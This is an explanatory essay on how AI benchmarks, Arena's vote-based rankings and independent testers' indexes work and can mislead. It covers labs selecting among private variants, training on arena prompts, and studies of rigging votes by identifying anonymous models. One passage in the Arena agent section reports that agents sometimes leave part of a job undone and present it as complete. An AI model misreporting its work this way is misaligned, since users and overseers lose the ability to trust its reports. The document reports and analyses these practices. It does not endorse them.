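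SWE-bench Pro has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Verdent, a company that sells AI coding tools, the benchmark has 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones besides the 731 that OpenAI audited. If the hidden tasks were built the same way as the audited ones, hundreds of them may be broken too, but outsiders have no way to check.

Making tasks public doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them properly. Labs advertised their SWE-bench Verified scores for eighteen months before OpenAI published its audit. Labs may also have access to private tasks. OpenAI can see part of FrontierMath, and anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers.

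Some secrecy is probably worth the drawbacks for a benchmark that labs use to claim progress, provided that people other than the author can check the tasks. An owner could let outside experts inspect them in confidence, or regularly publish a random sample and replace it with new tasks. Even a small sample can reveal a serious problem. Twelve problems picked at random from the original FrontierMath would have included about five with errors. The sample has to be random because an author choosing examples to publish will naturally choose ones that work.

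## How arenas rank models by votes, and how the rankings can mislead

An arena ranks models by users' votes. It has no answer key to leak, because users bring their own questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the best-known one in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. According to Arena, more than 10 million people use the site each month, and users have cast over 82 million votes.

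### From a vote to a score

When a user types a prompt, Arena sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which model wrote each answer. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

Arena is more likely to pick a public model for a battle if the model has a high score or its score is still uncertain, under rules that the company, then called LMArena, published in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Users therefore see good models more often, and new models collect votes faster. At least one of the two models in a battle must be public, but the other can be an unreleased model under a code name. The company reweights the battles so that its choice of pairs doesn't bias the scores.

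The share of battles a model wins would be a poor score, since a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If A and B have strengths π_A and π_B, A's chance of winning is π_A / (π_A + π_B). Arena puts the strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where a score R is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. The formula then becomes

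P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between the scores matters. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%.

Arena's software chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each gap is about 70 points, so A is about 141 points ahead of C and should win 69% of battles between them, even if the two have never been paired. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without trying every pair. But the method assumes that a model's strength is a single quantity. If C is good at exactly what A is bad at, the prediction will be wrong.

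For evenly matched models, one percentage point of the vote is worth about 7 points of score, which gives a score from n votes a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. With 4,262 votes, the 95% interval is about 10 points either way. That matches the published interval for Gemini 4 Carbon, the Google model that led the overall ranking in the week ending 22 November 2026. The scores and votes below come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, and the last column follows from the formula:

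| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Carbon's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 ± 4 | 44,364 | 55.6% |

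Voters comparing the first and tenth models blind would still prefer the tenth about 46% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other, so their order means almost nothing. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, had the same score as the new Claude Fable 5.2. No OpenAI model was in the top ten.

On Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, the gap between first and tenth was 81 points, which means the top model would win about 61% of votes against the tenth, rather than 54%. Differences between models are probably easier to see when users can open the page and click on things. A short chat question may not be hard enough to show what a newer model can do.

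### What voters reward

A vote records which answer a user preferred, but the user may not know which one was right, since people often ask models questions they can't answer themselves. A confident wrong answer can therefore beat a correct but hedged one.

Voters also respond to presentation. In *Does Style Matter?*, LMArena reported that its ranking changed when it controlled for length and markdown, the codes that produce headings, lists and bold type. The adjustment adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

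log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Style could be, for example, the length of the answer. γ is then the effect of length on the vote, which the software estimates from all the battles together. If voters chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always wrote the longer answer would gain 35 points without the adjustment, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November.

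If longer answers tend to be more complete, the adjustment also removes some credit for quality. It covers only the features that someone thought to measure, so flattery or a cheerful tone can still earn votes.

The questions are also not a fair sample of what people use AI for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a set of 33,000 published conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. At the time, Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most work on long documents. A company would therefore learn little from the ranking about how well a model reviews contracts.

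### Meta's other Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. But the score belonged to what Meta called an experimental chat version, which it had optimised for conversation and did not release. That version's answers in Arena were noticeably long, chatty and full of emojis.

Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves. It then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants, and denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test sets.

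The score of 1417 may well have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but Meta was wrong to use it to advertise a different model. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but a reader who saw only the rank would have assumed it applied to the model Meta was offering.

### Private tests and the competitor's complaint

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month. Singh and most of the other authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and the rest were at universities and a non-profit institute. Cohere develops language models and competes with the labs at the top of the ranking. The paper acknowledges that some of the authors had submitted models to Arena, and that the study began when they thought one of these was getting too few battles. This gives them an interest in the result, though much of their evidence comes from public data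 that others can check.

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with data on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some labs had tested many unreleased variants in Arena under code names and published only the score of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta in early 2025, in the weeks before Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

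In its reply, Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That is a fair point against a competitor's complaint, but the comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which had the most variants in the study.

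Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants. Both have a case, since the testing was no secret, but a small lab could have read the rules without realising that it was allowed to enter ten models and keep the best.

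### Lucky variants and better variants

Suppose a lab enters 50 identical copies of a model under different names. Their scores will vary around the true value by chance, and the highest will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the top-scoring copy will look about 14 points better than it is. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points for the same numbers of tests and votes, slightly less than this rough formula gives. A lead of either size would normally mean winning about 52% of the votes, but the top-scoring copy would win only half of its battles against another copy.

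The gain depends on how many variants the lab tries and how many votes each one gets:

| Votes per variant | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These can't both come from the same set-up, because trying more variants should raise the maximum score. Ten variants would produce a 100-point gain if their scores had a standard deviation of 65 points, and twenty would produce a 50-point gain if it were 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen that standard deviation arbitrarily and that it had nothing to do with real votes. Arena is right that the 100 points shouldn't be read as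 a measurement.

The error from luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If the winning copy keeps its 3,000 votes and gets another 3,000 after release, the expected error falls from 14 points to 7. After 24,000 new votes it is below 2, but by then the lab has already had launch-day coverage based on the early score.

The researchers also tried it on the real site, entering the same small image model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, since with intervals that wide, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a lab that can choose its best score benefits from this noise.

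In practice, variants differ in quality, and those differences raise the best score more than luck does. Suppose a lab tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 3,000 votes each. The best one will appear about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points reflect real differences between the variants, and new votes would remove only the 4 that come from luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model, and that any large gain has to come from a better model.

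But "better" here means that Arena's users like the model more, and the Llama 4 variant was better in that sense. The researchers' second experiment used two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059 in Arena, with nine models between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably at least partly real. A lab that saw those results would be tempted to release the higher-scoring version, even if the other was more useful for its customers' work.

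A lab that enters one model can't make this choice. Arena's figure of 11 points is a response to the charge that private tests produce false scores, but it doesn't measure the advantage of learning in advance what voters like.

### Who gets the prompts

A lab that serves its model to Arena through the lab's own programming interface receives the prompts from that model's battles. It can use them to learn what Arena's users ask or to train its next model. Singh and colleagues estimate that developers of proprietary models received 61.4% of this data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Developers of open-weight models received 29.7%, and developers of fully open-source models, who also publish their training code and data, received 8.9%.

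Arena complained that the researchers had understated open models' share of the data by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama, and said the correct share was 40.9%. But the two open categories in the full paper add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers. There were 124 open models and about 119 proprietary ones, so a proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as an open one on average.

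On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of Arena's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka got above 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a sensible way to run a free website, but it also means that the labs already at the top learn the most about what voters want.

Old prompts are useful because people keep asking the same things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Removing repeated prompts from several months of data shrank it by about a fifth.

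To find out how much training on such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
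|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Singh and colleagues conclude that labs can overfit to Arena, meaning they can raise their score there without making a model better in general.

Arena replied that ArenaHard is not the live arena, since it has fixed questions and a language model as judge. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings agree closely with those from human votes, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models in ordinary use and may not hold for a model just trained on this kind of data. On Arena's scale, going from 23.5% to 49.9% would mean gaining about 205 points, five times the gap between first and 22nd place in November. A commercial model is unlikely to gain that much from a few more prompts.

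Training a model on questions from Arena's users probably helps it answer their later questions, though the size of the gain is less certain. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on how the buyer will use the model. If a company's customers ask similar questions, the improvement is real for them, even if the model's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't rise.

### Models that stop playing

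The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share was 88% for open-weight models, 89% for open-source ones and 80% for proprietary ones. The difference is fairly small, and some removals are unavoidable because developers switch off old models. But a retired model's old votes stay in the calculation, which can distort the scores of models still in battles.

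Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model can distort the rankings, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and only 20% on the second. At first most battles used the first kind of task, and later most used the second. When all four models kept playing, D could recover from its early defeats. When D retired halfway, its rank was based on those defeats without the wins it would have had later. As a result, D ranked too low, B ranked too high because it had beaten D when D was at a disadvantage, and the order of all four models changed.

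The simulation's win rates are invented and rather extreme, so it can't show how wrong the real ranking was. But the conditions for the problem do exist. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Arena's prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was good at Russian and retired early would have missed the later battles that suited it.

### The rules after the dispute

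By September 2025 LMArena had changed several of its rules. It now said explicitly that every provider could test multiple variants before release, and it kept a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. If a model had collected its votes before release, LMArena marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. Its April proposal had applied this only to labs that tested more than ten models in parallel, so the final rule was broader. But the proposal had required 2,000 new votes, and LMArena no longer specified a number.

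The leaderboard would also list only models that the public could use, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. But a provider may still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. A lab can use it to give its model a manner that voters like but that customers who buy access to the plain model won't get.

The researchers wanted Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to set a limit on them, such as three per provider at a time. Arena adopted neither change, though these two would have done the most to limit selection. Under the September rules, it still sent the private scores only to the lab, and the number of variants depended on Arena's capacity. Publishing every score would let readers see that a score was the best of 27. It would also reveal unreleased products, and labs might stop submitting them. Users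 would then lose the previews that attract many of them to the site.

### Rigged votes and unstable ranks

Because the models near the top have such close scores, a small number of dishonest votes can change their order. To rise seven points, a model needs a win rate about one percentage point higher. An attacker could produce that by adding favourable votes equal to about 2% of the model's total, which would have been roughly 90 votes for Gemini 4 Carbon in November, or 550 for Gemini 4 Argon.

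To manipulate the ranking, an attacker first has to recognise which model wrote an anonymous answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model with more than 95% accuracy, and estimated from simulations that about a thousand votes could change the ranking. Arena's founders helped write the paper, and the team used the results to strengthen the site's defences against automated voting. A dishonest developer could recognise its own model's answers more easily than an outsider could, by looking them up in its records.

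*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in battles that don't include it, because the Bradley-Terry calculation links all the scores. For example, a vote against a rival, or against a model that the rival has often beaten, can help. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank. Neither study is evidence that anyone has rigged votes on the live site.

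Rankings can be fragile even when the votes are honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. Removing just two of about 57,000 votes in one Arena dataset changed which model came first. The top two models were almost tied, so a reader who looked at the confidence intervals would not have trusted their order, but headlines about a new number one usually leave those intervals out.

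Sometimes a score moves outside its stated interval. On the web-page ranking, GPT-6 Astra had 1786 ± 11 points in the week ending 11 October, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Six weeks later it had 1764 ± 8, while two Claude models near it had moved by six points or less. Its vote count had risen from 5,189 to 9,391. If the later total includes the earlier votes, the new ones alone imply a score of about 1737, nearly 50 points below the first. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Users may have started to ask for different things, or the model behind the name may have changed. The interval doesn't account for either possibility because it covers only random variation in the votes.

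### Who pays for the ranking

For its first two years, Arena was a research project with no revenue. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*, citing Bloomberg, reports that it was funded by grants and donations from Google's data-science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computing company Together AI. Google therefore helped fund a ranking in which its own models competed. The founders turned the project into a company in April 2025, and a month later it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* (2025).

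In September 2025 Arena began to sell AI Evaluations, a service that gives customers a detailed analysis of how a model does with its users. By June 2026 the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) points out that customers pay for what they use, so this revenue isn't recurring in the way subscription revenue is. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to StartupCafe's *„Unicornul” Arena, co-fondat de românul Ion Stoica, atrage 200 milioane dolari finanțare* (2026).

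Arena's customers include the labs it ranks. The Next Web reports that model labs and other businesses pay for the service, and Felicis, one of Arena's main investors, says the world's leading model developers use it. The labs do not appear to be shareholders, at least not large ones. The investors named in the three funding rounds are mostly venture capital firms, along with the University of California's investment office and the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell. But some labs share investors with Arena. Lightspeed, which helped lead the October round, has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, another leader of that round, was an early investor in OpenAI.

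The customers matter more than the shareholders because, according to Asplund in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, labs pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. A lab that tests 27 variants would then pay Arena more than one that tests three. The limit on variants that the Cohere researchers proposed would reduce that revenue, so Arena now has a financial reason to keep the rule its critics most wanted to change. This doesn't show that Arena adjusts anybody's score. Doing so would be risky, because labs pay for the service partly for the public's trust in the ranking.

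### Scores without new voters

A new model needs days to collect enough votes, so Arena built AutoEval, which produces a score in under an hour. It uses a reward model, a program trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena has the new model answer prompts from recent battles, and the reward model predicts whether people would prefer each new answer to the original one. Arena then calculates a score from these predictions in the usual way. The leaderboard labels the score as AutoEval until human votes arrive.

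To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the right one over 90% of the time. These results are good, though Arena was testing its own method. They are also less useful at the top of the ranking, where in November each model in the top ten was within eight points of the next.

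AutoEval also makes it easier to choose among variants. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the best models from a large pool before a full test with human voters. With human votes, luck affects a variant's score less as new votes come in, but a reward model's mistakes are more persistent. If it slightly overrates answers that end with a summary, it will do so every time, and a lab that tests hundreds of variants may select the ones that benefit from this error. Later human votes should correct the public score, but by then the lab has chosen which model to release.

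For agents, Arena has dropped the pairwise vote altogether. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens, as in a medical trial. A model's score is the difference between its results and the average across models. At launch the ranking averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the model managed to fix something after the user corrected it
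- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

The last two signals come from the computer rather than the user, so an agent can't improve them by charming the user. The other three still depend on the user noticing what went wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, and a user who believes this may click approve. The weights are also a choice, since an invented tool name counts as much in the average as the user's verdict on the whole task. Arena revised the signals in November 2026 and introduced an Agent Arena Index.

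Arena also announced an alignment index with its October funding round, which is supposed to measure how far AI systems depart from human values in real use. That is much harder to judge than which of two answers is nicer to read. Labs would also have more reason to worry about a bad result, and they are paying Arena to test their models.

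## How independent testers rerun the benchmarks

An outsider can check a lab's benchmark score by rerunning the fixed set of questions the lab says it used. Users' votes don't allow this check, because every voter asks a different question. Once a model is on sale, the tester needs only an account for the developer's programming interface (API) and enough money for the tokens.

### What an outside tester does

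Epoch AI runs its benchmarks with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. It leaves the temperature at the API's default and the system prompt empty, and runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. It publishes the code for its tasks and, for several benchmarks, a full log of each run, including the model's answers and their grades. Readers have to solve a CAPTCHA to open a log, which keeps bots from collecting the questions for training data.

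Artificial Analysis retries a question up to 30 times if the API fails, and a person reviews any question that still hasn't gone through. It sets the temperature at 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. Reasoning models may write as many tokens as their developer allows. The company says it tests all models under identical conditions, but the temperature and token limit depend partly on the developer. Using each developer's token limit is probably better than setting a strict common one, which would cut off some models before they finish reasoning.

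Even the rule for reading an answer can affect a model's score. In Epoch's GPQA runs, a model gets no credit unless it writes "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open-weight model, scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often didn't use the required format. Artificial Analysis looks for the same format first but then tries several others, such as "answer is B". This makes its scores a better measure of a model's knowledge, because Epoch's also depend on whether the model follows instructions.

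When a benchmark would cost too much to run, Epoch takes results from official leaderboards and other primary sources, and says it knows less about how those tests were done. It's therefore worth checking who ran the test behind any score on Epoch's site.

### How the testers earn their money

Epoch funds most of its benchmarking through philanthropic grants and donations. It also does some commissioned work, such as the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI paid for. Artificial Analysis is a business that advertises a premium subscription, strategy advice and benchmarking support in a highlights version of its industry report.

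The company also works with firms whose models it ranks. In November 2026 it helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark for office work with complicated visual files. One test in its main index, FrontierCode 2.0, comes from Cognition, the coding company whose praise for GPT-6 Astra appeared in OpenAI's launch announcement. Another comes from the automation company Zapier.

ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation, funded by donations, that tests models on its own puzzles. It published Astra's results on launch day, so it must have had early access to the model. Vals AI is a company that specialises in testing models on professional work such as law, tax and finance. It keeps its final test questions secret but has licensed separate practice questions for some of its benchmarks, so a developer that buys them can prepare for the style of the test.

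None of the four depends on selling a frontier model, which removes the most obvious reason to favour one. But a tester that earns money from labs could lose customers over a bad result, and one that gets early access could lose that access. Published logs are a good protection because they let outsiders check the grading, whoever paid for it. Logs would also reveal secret questions, so Epoch publishes FrontierMath logs only for the public problems.

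### How far reported scores differ

Epoch AI compared reported and measured scores on GPQA-Diamond for eight models, one from each developer. It chose the best-performing model from each that it had tested itself. The last column here is the reported score minus Epoch's:

| Model | Reported | Measured by Epoch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
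| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of Epoch's own score. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.5, while statistical significance requires a ratio of about 2. None of the eight ratios came close to 2, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

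The test couldn't have detected a small overstatement, though, because the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points. A lab would have had to inflate its score by four to six points to be caught. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive, since the labs and Epoch used the same 198 questions.

Only seven of the labs' scores in the table are self-reported, because Mistral's came from a third party that the company endorsed. Six of the seven are higher than Epoch's, and on average the seven are 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, six or more would be above it about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of favourable reporting, and a gap of about a point makes little difference to a buyer.

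Epoch's comparison used only one model per developer. For Anthropic it used Opus 4.1, where the gap between Anthropic's score and Epoch's was under two points. The gap was much larger for an earlier model. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch blamed differences in the test settings, but couldn't identify them because labs often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

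OpenAI's o3 had a larger gap on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced a score of just over 25% in December 2024, but when it released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured about 10%. OpenAI had said that the December result used a lot of test-time compute. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger internal harness or different problems, since the earlier set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI's claim may therefore have been accurate for the system it tested, but customers couldn't buy that system.

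Both cases are old, and labs now publish more about their settings. But scores on agent tests can still differ widely, as when Astra scored 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under different conditions. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which conditions to use rather than about what happened.

An independent score can also be higher than one produced under the benchmark's original rules. Zapier's AutomationBench tests whether an agent can carry out office tasks across several business programs. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for completed objectives, but gives zero for the whole task if the agent breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis allowed at least two hours per task, which it describes as well above the usual duration. A lab that used the default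 time limits could get a lower score than the independent tester, even if neither made a mistake.

To compare labs' claims on agent tests fairly, a tester would have to repeat each lab's harness, time limit and scoring rule, then change them one at a time. Subtracting one published score from another mixes reporting errors with differences in the test.

### How weights make an index

Artificial Analysis combines its results into the Intelligence Index, which many readers treat as a single measure of how good a model is. If sᵢ is a model's score on test i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that test, then

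Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_Ns_N)

where the weights add up to 1. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, uses nine tests. Four categories each count for a quarter of the total:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
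| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase is the company's own test of long office projects. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, CritPt tests physics, and HLE-Diamond contains 1,000 Humanity's Last Exam questions. AA-Omniscience gives a model two scores, up to 10 points for answering factual questions correctly and up to 5 for not making things up, so a model that declined every question would still get 5 points.

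The weights given to each test can affect a model's index score as much as its answers do. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Artificial Analysis weights the tests at 10% and 15% respectively, so together they add 10.5 points to Kimi's index score (0.10 × 67 + 0.15 × 25.5). Swapping the weights would raise that to 12.6 points. To justify either choice, the company would have to decide which kind of programming matters more.

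AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Judges compare the models' work in pairs and check it against a list of requirements, and the company combines the results on a scale like the one used in arenas. It then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A lead of 85 Elo points, roughly what Astra had over GPT-5.6 Sol in September, becomes 4.25 points out of 100 on that test and, at 15% weight, about 0.6 points on the index.

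Artificial Analysis uses language models from three of the labs in the ranking to judge the pairwise comparisons. It uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to reduce the risk that one judge's bias toward its own company's models decides the result. Only one of the three judges each comparison, however, so the panel balances these biases across many comparisons but doesn't prevent them in any single one.

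A new grader can change scores even if the models' answers stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models for three tests and updated a test of banking tasks. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models. The company had checked that the new grader agreed well with human judgement, so the later score is probably more accurate, but a chart that included both the old and new scores would make the model appear to have improved when it hadn't.

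### Three scores in a few days

OpenAI's launch table for Astra put the model at 61 on the Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. On 4 September, the day after the launch, Artificial Analysis replaced the version behind those figures, and it soon revised the index again:

| Index version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Weight on private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (at launch) | 61 | 66 | 20% |
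| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | 40% |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 45% |

The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced some easy tests with harder ones, not because either model had become worse. It dropped GPQA-Diamond as saturated and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, on which Astra, the best model, scored 33.2%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had spent months preparing version 5 and had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches. It decided to bring some of them forward because models were improving so quickly. It also wanted more private tests, to make the index harder for labs to game.

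Critics objected to the timing of the change. Under the old version, Astra had scored 61 at launch, about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two points below Claude Opus 5's August score. Many users found this implausible, and the critics suspected that the company had rushed to change the index because the result looked wrong. In version 4.3, Astra scored 53 and Opus 5 scored 51.

If a tester changes a method only when the result surprises it, the ranking will drift towards what people already believe. A bad result may be a reason to look for faults, but results that nobody questions may have the same faults. The revisions helped Astra against Fable 5.1, whose lead shrank from about four and a half points to two and then disappeared.

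The choice of new tests doesn't look designed to help OpenAI, though. AA-Briefcase had the largest weight of any test in version 4.2, and two Claude models led it. GDP.pdf, where Astra led Fable 5.1 by seven points, had a smaller weight. In version 4.3, Astra's seven-point lead on the new Terminal-Bench was worth only 0.7 of an index point. The company also had good reasons to drop a saturated test and use more private ones. It could have avoided much of the suspicion by committing to a schedule, or by publishing scores from both versions for a few weeks after each change.

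The equal index scores also didn't reflect a large difference in price. In version 4.3, Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task, less than half of Fable 5.1's $7.63.

### Version 5 and the open models

Artificial Analysis released version 5 on 28 October 2026. It raised the private share, which counts tests with secret questions or secret answers, to 60%. It also removed GDPval, SciCode and two other tests, and added FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes the code of real open-source projects. Each change must meet the standards the project's maintainers would apply before accepting it, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero.

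Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58. The gap to the leader grew the most for open-weight models. IT之家 reports that the best of them had been 3 points behind in version 4.3 and was now 12 behind. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models that people could already download, GLM-5.3 and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

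IT之家 concluded that private questions had removed points that open models had gained from training on public ones. This is plausible, but two of the widest gaps it cites are on tests that Artificial Analysis doesn't classify as private, so secrecy can't explain them. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between them overall. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra scored 63% and Kimi 34%. Harder tasks may explain much of the rest. To separate the effects of secrecy and difficulty, Artificial Analysis would need to compare public and private questions of the same difficulty.

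Reasoning effort affected scores more than the choice between some companies' models. Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, a difference nearly twice its lead over Kimi, while its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A customer who chooses it for its top-ranked score of 58 but runs it on the cheapest setting will get much weaker results than the ranking shows.

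Artificial Analysis has published nine versions of the index since January 2026, including minor ones, so a score means little without its version number. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, therefore keeps a separate entry for each version in his gallery of language models and leaves a gap where a model has no new score. For comparisons over time, the company has introduced the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put models evaluated on different tests on one scale. This works only if enough models have been evaluated on both the old and new tests.

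### When another model answers

When an outside tester sends a question to a service, the answer may not come from the named model. Claude Fable 5's safety filter, for example, passes some tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so Artificial Analysis lists the model as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)".

Suppose the main model solves 80% of tasks and the fallback solves 60%, and the filter intervenes at random. The effect depends on how often it does so:

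| Share of tasks rerouted | With fallback | Blocked tasks score zero | Blocked tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 40% | 80% |

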